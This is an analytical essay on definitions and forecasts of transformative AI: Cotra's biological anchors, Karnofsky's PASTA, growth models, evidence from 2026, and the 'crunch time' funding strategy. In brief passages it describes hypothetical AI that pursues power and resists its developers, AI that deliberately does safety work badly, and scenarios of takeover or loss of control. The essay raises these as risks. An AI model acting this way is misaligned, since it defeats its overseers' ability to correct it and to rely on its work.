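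He found that Cotra had been right about a great deal. Computation drove progress, and developers built enormous data centres. She had forecast a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records on other subjects predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million even by 2030.

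Cotra's main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%, a threefold improvement. Her evidence came mostly from one study of image recognition. The study found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet, a famous 2012 network, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra chose a lower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a task as broad as hers. Alexander explains that the opposite happened because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while there was much more room for improvement at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

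By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected usable computation, counting better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. This error compounds every year, so it changes the forecast date a great deal. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about 12 orders of magnitude, starting from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3. Counting from 2020, covering that distance would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, giving 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, giving 2032. When another writer, John Crox, put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's more detailed model, the result was 2030.

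Cotra had also left out how AI would help with AI research before it became transformative. Davidson added this in 2023, and Alexander reports that the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Neither mistake concerns her definition of transformative AI.

Alexander's verdict is fairly generous. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes it, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much computation advanced AI needs and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Crox's corrections can't answer that objection because they concern how fast computation grows, not how much is needed. Alexander replies in effect that the anchors cancel out. Keeping only the one he finds most plausible, the human brain judged over hours or days, hardly changes the result, though he admits this may have been luck. His other evidence is that the 2030 date matches what informed people believed in 2026,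 but a forecast can match current opinion and still be wrong.

Kokotajlo's experience shows how much freedom the method gives its users. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each number to the one he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can produce either 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that "the intuition comes first". Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they were still central. But the spreadsheet let two people who disagreed by 20 years see which numbers they disagreed about, which nobody could do with the private conversations of 2016.

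Most of these verdicts treat the report as a forecast of AGI. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, had introduced it as a report on when "human-level AI" would arrive, and his later review refers to AGI throughout. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that Cotra forecast tenfold growth, that nothing has yet proved that forecast wrong, and that 2045 is a reasonable median for such growth.

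The objection reads the definition correctly, but it defends less of the forecast than it seems to. Cotra dated the point when a developer could afford to train a sufficiently capable model. If that point comes in 2030, her calculation was off by about 20 years, regardless of when growth takes off. The definition also assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, so she couldn't blame bans or public distrust for a long gap between the model and the growth. A shortage of factories, energy or materials could explain the gap, but then she would have been wrong to judge that a virtual human is enough for tenfold growth. Someone might conclude that she predicted the ability too late and the growth too early.

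### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

In his 2022 review, Alexander wrote that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably supplied most of the money in AI safety. An error in its forecasts could therefore affect the whole field. On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that the organisation's timelines had been too long and that staff had reached them by invalid reasoning. He said these beliefs were "in control of funding" and crowded out saner ones. His main example was Cotra's median, which he described as a forecast of AGI 30 years away. He made the same complaint about the organisation's estimates of how likely AI was to cause a disaster.

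Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that people who expected AI sooner had been able to direct substantial amounts of money before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He would not accept as proof that some staff had held other views, or that Open Philanthropy had publicly conceded a 10% chance of an early date. He compared that concession to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship telling everyone that there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week, while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats.

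One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the organisation's view around 2020, but doubted that it had affected grants for technical research much. A funder can do more about AI that arrives soon, so it may plan for an early date even if it thinks a later one is more likely. Another commenter said that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines, and quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that he would have given AI a lower priority without the chance of it arriving within 20 years. That statement is good evidence because he published it long before anyone had a reason to defend the organisation's record.

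Karnofsky replied that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or even three years left. He conceded that his timelines might have been bad. In 2021 he had thought transformative AI was as likely as not to arrive by 2060, and he now gave it more than a 50% chance by about 2031. But he argued that someone can predict poorly and still decide well, just as a trader can make sensible purchases without working out every possible future price of a stock. People with shorter timelines had urged him to spend faster and put less effort into policy, and he still thought that would often have been worse.

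Yudkowsky also suspected a subtler influence, in which researchers sense what a funder believes and adjust their work to suit it. The commenter from the research centre remembered that a member of Open Philanthropy's staff had once declined to share an opinion for this reason. After September 2020, that precaution would not have worked well for opinions about AI timelines, because anyone could download Cotra's report.

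The replies make a good case that Open Philanthropy did not simply plan for 2050, but they don't show that the forecast did no harm. Cotra had told Filan that if the chance of an early date was in the tens of percent, AI should get a larger share of the money. Her model put the chance by 2036 at the bottom of that range, and with the right figure for algorithms it would have been several times higher. Karnofsky says that a chance of 10–50% already felt like "plenty to motivate urgent action". By Cotra's reasoning, a funder who put the chance near 50% should still have spent more on AI than one who put it near 10%.

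## Automated science as the test: the "most important century" essays

Anyone could check Cotra's calculation, but few people will read 200 pages of technical forecasting. Karnofsky was frustrated that Open Philanthropy was basing very large decisions on a belief that nobody had explained clearly in one place. In the summer of 2021 he tried to explain it in *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, said the series set out part of the worldview behind the strategy and grants of Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, which works on humanity's long-run future. Karnofsky also changed the milestone in the essays from a rate of economic growth to the automation of science.

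### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (10 August 2021), Karnofsky defined transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". His examples of earlier changes on that scale were the industrial revolution, the agricultural revolution and the emergence of humans. This definition is much vaguer than Cotra's threshold, since someone could argue that the internet also brought people into a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky referred readers to Cotra's report for a fuller definition and focused the essay on one kind of AI that he thought could be transformative.

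He called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed" to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or several that together do this.

Karnofsky chose automated science as the test partly because he believed that a shortage of human minds limited innovation, so AI that removed the shortage could speed up everything that depends on new ideas. He also wanted to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate about AGI. An AI scientist would not need every human ability, and he thought something narrower than AGI would be "plenty" to make this century the most important in history.

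Karnofsky described how developers might build PASTA using roughly the machine learning methods of 2021. In the crudest version, an AI would play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", with moves such as downloading papers, designing experiments and working out manufacturing processes. Human judges would rate how much the AI was speeding up research, and training would reinforce the behavior that earned high ratings.

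He thought this would be wildly impractical. He expected developers to train separate systems to write papers, criticise blueprints or check other systems' work, and then train "manager" AIs to assign the tasks. Many of these systems would start as commercial products that helped human researchers. Eventually, some set of them could do everything in research that used to require a person. If PASTA arrives like this, it will have no launch date, and people may argue for years about whether any research task still requires a person.

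He also thought this way of building PASTA could make it dangerous. Developers would select systems for their results and know very little about their inner workings. Suppose a system earns high ratings whenever it gains control of more electric power, because that often accompanies technological progress. It might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it is powerful enough to resist them.

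### What Karnofsky kept from 2016

PASTA derives from the science condition in the detailed definition, which required AI to be able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a transformative technology. Karnofsky kept the requirement of full automation but dropped the requirement that people eventually credit the resulting technology with a transition. Two identical AI systems would therefore be classified the same way, whatever became of their inventions.

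Karnofsky therefore defines PASTA by what it can do. The definition doesn't include its effect on the world, so he had to argue for that separately, and he could turn out to be wrong. In the 2016 definition, transformative AI was important by definition, so the change makes the reasoning easier to check.

The new test is harder to pass in one respect. An AI that could invent cheap fusion power unaided, and nothing else, might have met the science condition, but PASTA must be able to do essentially all the work of science and technology. Karnofsky presented PASTA as narrower than AGI, and it does cover fewer subjects.

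The PASTA test left out the other two conditions from 2016. An AI that could do most of the world's jobs but no original research would not be PASTA, nor would one that let a government watch its whole population. Either might still bring about a qualitatively different future, and Karnofsky did not claim that PASTA was the only route to one. Elsewhere in the essays, he discussed political control as something that might follow from an explosion in technology. A reader who remembers only PASTA could easily overlook the possibility that AI could support a dictatorship without any new science.

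### How ideas could pay for more researchers

The argument that PASTA would change the world depends on a feedback loop. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* (2021) introduces this loop with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. In standard economic models, output depends on labour, capital (machines, energy sources and so on) and productivity. For most of history, people had ideas that raised productivity, the extra output fed more children, and the larger population had more ideas.

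In the late nineteenth century the loop broke. People in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer instead of more numerous. A copying machine would restore the loop, and so would PASTA:

1. AI researchers have ideas, some of them about better computers and more efficient AI.
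2. The ideas raise output and make each AI researcher cheaper to run.
3. People, or the AI systems themselves, spend some of the extra output on computers that run more AI researchers.
4. The larger workforce has ideas faster than before.

Karnofsky thought the AI of 2021 could not do this because humans still had to do part of the work of innovation, and the human population grows slowly.

An example adapted from one of his footnotes shows the difference. An economy starts with 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. Each worker's ideas raise everyone's productivity by 0.05% a year, so 100 workers raise it by 5%. In one version, the workers are human, and their number grows by 1% a year however much they produce. In the other, they are AI systems, and every ten units of output add one more system.

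| Year | Output with human workers | Growth over previous year | Output with AI workers | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 | 6.1% | 116 | 15.5% |
| 6 | 135 | 6.3% | 229 | 21% |
| 11 | 184 | 6.5% | 839 | 38% |
| 16 | 254 | 6.8% | 15,793 | 146% |

The AI economy starts faster because its workforce grows by 10% in the first year rather than 1%. That alone would make growth fast but fairly steady. Growth accelerates because extra output pays for extra workers, who raise productivity, and the resulting output pays for still more workers. In the human economy, extra output doesn't add workers, so the growth rate hardly changes.

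The example makes the generous assumption that ideas never become harder to find. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* explains that if they do, a growing population may be needed just to keep growth constant. Rich countries have roughly fit this pattern since 1900. If ideas became harder to find, the AI economy would also accelerate more slowly, and it would stop accelerating if they became hard enough to find. Two of Karnofsky's colleagues had already worked on whether that would happen in the real economy.

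### Twelve thousand years of growth

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for a mathematical pattern in gross world product since 10,000 BCE. His series begins at $1.6 billion a year, based on an estimated 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. On average, the economy had grown faster as it got larger. He fitted a model that allowed for random shocks such as the Black Death and ran it forward from 2019 thousands of times. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

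Output cannot become infinite. Roodman recalled that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population and predicted, apparently in jest, that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote.

Roodman still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result, because the model was close to the ones economists teach. He showed this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles, as it would if someone built a second copy of every factory and staffed it. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, to four, because every factory can use the same idea at once. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units, from two to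 six. Each has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever people spend on research.

He took the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. The model also fitted some periods badly, since growth was much faster in the nineteenth century than earlier data implied and has been slower since 1990. Its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, more than double the usual rate.

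In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) attributed the recent misfit to the demographic transition. Karnofsky had prompted Davidson to investigate whether the world economy might grow by 30% a year before 2100. Roodman's model gave a median of 2043 for the first such year, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. But the model assumes that extra output still leads to extra people, so Davidson thought nobody should trust that forecast unless AI could replace human workers. If it could, the old feedback loop would resume, and many ordinary growth models would predict explosive growth even if ideas kept getting harder to find.

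The historical half of this argument is less secure than the arithmetic. Davidson supported it with a study of five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Ranking them by population in 10,000 BCE gives the same order as ranking them by technology in 1500, as one would expect if more people have more ideas. But five cases are very few, and Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on long-run growth attribute the acceleration to a single change around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect another acceleration from AI. Estimates of ancient output are too uncertain to show which explanation is right.

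Davidson gave at least a 30% chance that good enough AI would arrive in time for explosive growth by 2100, and at least a one in three chance that it would then cause that growth. Multiplying the two gives his minimum of 10%. His central estimate was about 25%, which he called unstable. He gave a higher chance, about 40%, to growth slowing until the economy took around 50 years to double.

Economists were far more sceptical. Coefficient Giving's full version of Davidson's report cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year, on average, until 2100. Nobody had asked them about advanced AI or shown them how growth had accelerated before 1900, and they rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. These limitations weaken the survey as evidence against Davidson, but he still has little expert support.

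Davidson considered unforeseen bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to explosive growth. Growth might be held up by a wait for raw materials, or by experiments that cannot be sped up. He also took seriously the possibility that AI would never automate a few essential tasks, and that there is a natural limit to how fast a human economy can grow. He thought the lack of any sign of explosive growth in particular industries was a reason not to expect it within about 20 years. In reply, he pointed out that a single country could remove the obstacles and benefit from doing so, and that China's economy had grown by an average of 9.5% a year for four decades. He put the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at under 50%, but admitted that he had spent very little time on that question.

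Davidson found that the models predicted explosive growth under realistic assumptions if AI could automate both research and the production of goods and services. If AI could automate only one of these, they predicted explosive growth under some realistic assumptions but not others. PASTA, as Karnofsky defined it, only has to automate research, so Davidson's more confident result would apply to it only if it could also automate production.

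### Why this century might matter most

Karnofsky's larger claim in *The Most Important Century* is that people may develop technologies this century that displace present-day humans as the main force in the world, and that whatever replaces them may then build stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. If both are true, people alive today have the last chance to influence how the transition happens.

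PASTA is the reason to think it could happen this soon. An explosion in research might quickly lead to digital people, which are computer simulations of humans or of beings one could call their descendants. Anyone with enough computers could copy digital people, run them faster than biological humans and house them anywhere in space. Alternatively, PASTA systems with aims of their own might become the main force.

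The claim that the result would last for billions of years depends on what Karnofsky calls lock-in. Digital people need not age or die, and whoever designed their virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever a particular ruler or religion began to lose its dominance. This could make a dictatorship permanent, though it could also permanently protect human rights. He later named lock-in as another weak point that he could have explained better.

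Many readers will distrust anyone who says that their own century is the most important ever, and Karnofsky wrote that the same suspicion kept him sceptical for years. He answered that the present is strange on any view. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the galaxy does not have enough atoms to support that. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up or end in collapse. But this change might not come for thousands of years, and a gentle slowdown starting in 2050 would fit the argument just as well as PASTA. The argument makes it easier to believe that a century could be extraordinary, but it does not make this century likely to be the one.

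The case for this century in particular comes from Karnofsky's forecasts. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, relying mainly on Cotra's biological anchors. Her method estimated when a model would be able to do roughly what a remote worker does. PASTA might arrive later than that, because it also has to cover hands-on research unless AI can find ways around it.

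The chance of an explosion also depends on how likely PASTA would be to cause one. Multiplying Karnofsky's two-thirds by Davidson's minimum of one-third gives about 22% by 2100, close to Davidson's central estimate. That is much lower than a reader of the essays might expect, but it would be more than enough for a funder who accepts projects with a 90% chance of failure.

The essays offer less help on what such a funder should do. Karnofsky found it "very unclear" whether the transition would be good or bad, and stressed that it could go many different ways. He ended with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, asking readers to take whatever steps seemed good on almost any view and to put themselves in a better position to act later. A guide to the essays on Cold Takes adds that people cannot assume the "wilder, wackier" risks of AI are far off and can wait until they have dealt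 with nearer ones.

This advice seems rightly cautious for such an enormous claim. With billions of years at stake, even a tiny chance of improving the outcome could appear to outweigh every other use of money, which is the kind of reasoning Karnofsky had rejected in 2012. He forecast more than a tiny chance that PASTA would arrive, but he had no comparable estimate of how much any grant could change what happens afterwards.

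### If AI can do only 99% of the work

In *Weak point in “most important century”* (28 October 2021), Karnofsky described what he considered the weakest point in the series. He still thought that AI able to automate everything needed for science and technology would have the effects he described. But AI might automate only 99% of it, and the remaining 1% could hold back everything else. For example, AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get a regulator's approval.

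How much the work AI can't speed up would hold back research depends on how long that work takes. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and AI does everything instantly except for one week of human work. Projects would still run 100 times faster. But if a new drug takes ten years to develop, including four years of clinical trials, and AI did everything except the trials instantly, the drug would still take four years, only two and a half times faster. A tenfold gain would require the slow part to take no more than a tenth of the original time.

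A large AI workforce could also pursue many projects at once, so total progress might speed up more than any single project does, until laboratories, materials or willing patients ran out. The feedback loop is more fragile than a speedup in one project, because it needs every scarce input to grow along with the number of AI researchers. If each project still needs a week from a human scientist, the supply of scientists limits how many projects can run. Davidson cites economic models in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while. Growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks, or takes over all of them.

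The objection also affects the evidence about dates. Karnofsky had cited surveys in which AI researchers forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. He acknowledged that respondents might have been picturing slightly less capable machines, or machines that were capable enough but not trusted by the public. Such machines might arrive by the forecast dates but have a far smaller effect.

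Karnofsky accepted most of this. He agreed that his conclusions required extreme automation and that he had not shown how people could achieve it, but he replied that the automation could be limited to a few activities. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough, because these would supply the energy, materials and computing power to make more of themselves.

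The reply answers the worry that some jobs will always need people, since most jobs have nothing to do with making computers or robots. It is a weaker answer to the worry about physical delays, because mines and chip factories take years to build and engineers have to test new machines in the real world. AI might shorten these delays by simulating more and building differently, but Karnofsky did not estimate by how much. He said his confidence came partly from many conversations and from judging how well informed the different parties were, and admitted that this was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate.

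People were still arguing about physical delays in 2025. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed Narayanan's suggestion that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A self-driving car, for example, has to drive in real traffic before it can learn from its failures. Developers must wait for that data, and the public may not want to be test subjects. This limit applies to both AI development and the research that AI does, so it could delay PASTA's arrival and then slow its effects.

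### Cotra's 2022 wording

In July 2022, Cotra took up Karnofsky's approach in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022). She repeated his phrase about a qualitatively different future and added "via an explosion in science and technology R&D". She thought the world could plausibly develop such AI in the next 15 to 30 years.

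Her new wording has no growth threshold and makes science part of the definition, whereas Karnofsky had treated PASTA as one kind of transformative AI among others. AI that multiplied growth tenfold by doing everyone's existing work, without discovering anything, would meet her 2020 definition but not the new one. Conversely, AI that compressed a century of research into a few years might meet the new definition well before anyone had built enough factories to raise growth to 30%. In her update on timelines that year, Cotra gave a lower bar for transformative AI as one of her reasons for expecting it sooner, so part of the change in her forecast came from the change in definition.

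The new wording does focus on the central disagreement about AI, which is how much it will speed up science and technology. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Cotra observed that people's expectations of this speedup correlate strongly with their views on the risks of AI, and that experts' expectations of AI's impact differ by a factor of a thousand.

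## How the definitions apply in 2026, and whether funders need an earlier milestone

When Karnofsky defined transformative AI, no system came close to meeting any version of his definition. By December 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but it had added little to economic output. How close transformative AI now seems depends heavily on which version of the definition one applies.

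### What AI could do by December 2026

The clearest evidence of ability comes from mathematics. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself, and the paper gives an example of one that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

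In late November, three computer scientists posted a faster method of finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. They credited AI with the main ideas and said their own part was verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who discussed the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), thinks such use of AI has become standard.

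METR measures a model's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's newsletter, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The range is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. In January, Cotra had expected the best models to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing this result, she guessed that they would pass 100 hours.

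AI developers still needed their engineers. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026).

The 88% figure measures how often people were involved, not how much work they did. Suppose every code change used to take an engineer the same amount of time, and AI now makes 12% of them alone. If each of the other changes takes an engineer half as long as before, the engineers' total work falls to 44% of what it was (0.88 × 0.5), so the same team can make 2.3 times as many changes. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the team can make only 1.3 times as many.

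AI does best where a computer can check the result, such as a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon for easily checked software tasks at around 20 times that for METR's tasks. The horizon for tasks picked at random inside AI companies is shorter than METR's. Cotra thinks this is because developers can train a model on whether its code ran, but have no comparably quick signal for whether it managed a large team well for a year.

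AI's economic effects were small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the stock market boom that came with it. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

### Seven definitions, one case

The verdicts in the table are the author's own reading of this evidence.

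| Definition | Verdict, December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Unmet | Many professions need a capable body, and AI still needs help with many of the others |
| Broad definition (2016) | Undecided | Nobody can see a new industrial revolution yet, but existing AI may have locked one in |
| Science condition | Unmet | People still guide most research and carry out most experiments |
| Jobs condition | Unmet | AI needs help even with much of the desk work it does best |
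| Direct condition | Undecided | Only hindsight could show that AI surveillance or weapons had driven a transition |
| Tenfold growth | Unmet | The measured effects are far too small, and AI is not yet equal to a good remote worker |
| PASTA | Unmet | AI automates some steps of research, but not all of them |

Of the definitions, HLMI is the one that AI most clearly has not met. AI can settle a famous problem in mathematics but still cannot do most of the work of a nurse, a plumber or a cook. It also struggles with some work that isn't physical. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites AI's difficulty with running a business alongside a mathematical breakthrough.

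The jobs condition is closer to being met, at least if jobs are weighted by wages, because well-paid people do much of their work at a computer. DeepMind's 88% is imperfect evidence that AI cannot yet do this work unaided. The code behind a leading AI model is harder than most office work, so AI might need help with it and still be able to keep an ordinary firm's accounts. On the other hand, tests catch many mistakes in code, and no comparable check catches a bad decision about which customer to see first.

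To meet Cotra's threshold, world growth would have to rise from about 3% a year to as much as 30%, an increase of 27 percentage points. Even if the 0.3% rise in output that Furman found had all happened in one year, it would have added 0.3 points to that year's growth, about a ninetieth of what the definition requires. Furman's figure covers only the United States, and most of the money went on imports, so it leaves out some of the effect elsewhere. But it also counts spending on building AI, whereas Cotra's definition concerns what people can produce by using it.

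Her definition also assumed that people would use the software wherever it was profitable. Slow growth alone therefore doesn't prove that AI falls short, because companies might have been slow to adopt it. DeepMind still needed people for most changes to its code, which is stronger evidence because the company has every reason to use AI fully and the staff to do it.

The conclusion is the same for the science condition and PASTA, but progress in mathematics counts more towards PASTA. An AI that could do everything a mathematician does would have automated a whole field, and the invariant subspace paper suggests that AI can do nearly all of that work for some problems. That is progress towards PASTA, although laboratory work would still have to be automated. It does little to meet the science condition, because a theorem about infinite-dimensional spaces is unlikely to lead to a technology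 that changes civilisation. In the network paper, AI supplied the ideas but people had to verify the result, so the work would also fail both tests on a strict reading.

Nobody can tell in December 2026 whether AI has met the broad definition because, as Muehlhauser clarified, a change counts once it is more or less locked in. Existing models and data centres may already have made a new industrial revolution inevitable, or investors may lose patience in 2028 and nothing much may follow. A funder who waits until the definition is clearly met would therefore have to wait for historians to judge it in hindsight.

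The definitions by ability can at least be applied now, and all of them are unmet. AI may soon meet some and not others. If AI learned to do every desk job next year, it would probably meet the jobs condition, measured by wages, but fall short of HLMI on most readings, since so many professions are physical. Whether it met PASTA would depend on how much research it could do without physical work. Growth might hardly change for years while people built factories and robots.

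This unevenness partly supports Karnofsky's decision to use a term that didn't require general intelligence. He expected systems that would be far better than people in some areas but lack many ordinary human abilities, which is a fair description of the AI of 2026. But he also suggested that such systems might transform the world, and so far the mathematics has had no visible effect of that kind.

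AGI has become harder to apply for a different reason, which is that people disagree about whether it already exists. Planned Obsolescence reports that the policy writer Dean Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, and that Cotra and many others who worry about AI risk disagreed. In their 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra told Wiblin about a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can. About seven of the ten speakers expected it by 2030, but eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked about the apparent conflict, some replied that AGI more or less existed already.

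She thinks this is a problem, because people who believe AGI has arrived and see that little has changed may conclude that AGI was never very important. A definition by consequences avoids that mistake, because AI meets it only by causing change on the scale of an industrial revolution.

### Crunch time

Cotra proposes watching for an earlier event, when AI starts to automate the research that improves AI. In the interview, recorded while she was still a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, she and Wiblin called the period around this event "crunch time".

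She imagines that AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading developer. Progress that would otherwise have taken 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The AI at that point may not be very dangerous, but it could soon produce successors that nobody can control. She assumes by default that this would take about 12 months. In that time, people would have an enormous supply of skilled AI labour, and she wants them to redirect as much of it as possible from improving AI to protecting society.

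AI could work on keeping the next generation of AI honest and under control. It could find and fix security flaws in power grids and weapons systems before criminals discovered them. It could also help detect new diseases, design treatments and find compromises that rival governments would accept. Cotra picks the automation of AI research as the time to do this partly because time will then be short. Another reason is that AI will be good at improving AI, so people could use it to add abilities it still lacks, such as skill in biology or moral philosophy.

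Before crunch time, she would fund things that take a long time and that AI could not speed up much later. Her main example is stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines. Another is public acceptance of a US-China agreement to slow AI down, because such an idea may need years to become familiar before anyone considers using it.

She also wants the funder to keep checking whether AI can do its grantees' work, and to move money towards research that AI does well. She said that if AI became really good at mathematics, the funder might deliberately shift its technical grants towards more mathematical projects. Whether to do so became a practical question after the proofs of late 2026.

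During crunch time, grants would pay for different things. When she spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for people's salaries. She thought most of it might need to go to AI services or rented computer chips within a few years, so that AI could do the work instead. Wiblin suggested the organisation might keep billions of dollars ready for this, and she agreed that the comparison with salaries supported the idea.

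A cash reserve might not buy much computation, because everyone would want it at once. Cotra suggested buying shares in companies such as Nvidia, whose value should rise with the price of chips, or owning chips and renting them out until they were needed. If a funder keeps $1 billion in cash and the price of computation triples, the money buys a third as much. If half had been in shares that also tripled, the funder would have $2 billion ($0.5 billion + $1.5 billion), enough for two-thirds of what $1 billion used to buy. This only helps if the shares follow the price and somebody is willing to sell computation.

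That second condition may be the harder one to meet. A developer with a large lead might keep its best model to itself and use all its chips to make a better one. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close together when crunch time begins, which would force them to sell access, but she is very unsure what happens after that. If AI improves faster as it gets better, a company that starts a month ahead can end up with a much larger lead.

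Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies will not redirect enough of their AI labour. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might put only 100 of them on safety because of pressure to stay ahead of competitors. The AI might also have goals of its own and deliberately do the protective work badly. The plan also needs at least six months, which people can anticipate, between AI becoming useful and becoming uncontrollable. If that change took only days or weeks, there would be no time to use the reserve.

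She worried about delay within Open Philanthropy, where two or three, sometimes four, layers of staff had to be convinced before a grant went ahead, and nobody had worked out how to approve a billion dollars for AI labour. Coefficient Giving has since dealt with part of this. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The organisation also encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, so it is not saving all its money for later.

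### Has crunch time begun?

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She gave 5% to AI that beats the best human experts at any task done on a computer, 2.5% to AI that can sustain itself without people, and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control. Some forecasters who generally expected faster AI progress than she did thought her 10% was a bit high. By March she thought it was about right again, and wrote that for the first time she could see no solid trend that ruled out full automation soon.

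One of Cotra's reasons is that a project that takes months usually consists of smaller ones, whereas a one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is hard to divide among several people. If AI could reliably do tasks that take a person 80 hours, some AI systems might manage a project while others did the parts, and together they could work on projects of any size. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But even if it works only partly, full automation could come sooner than the measured time horizons suggest.

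The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, estimates that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. It also gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down.

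Automated AI research is a more specific milestone than a new industrial revolution, but it also needs a definition. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a good test because a company can compare what it would lose in each case.

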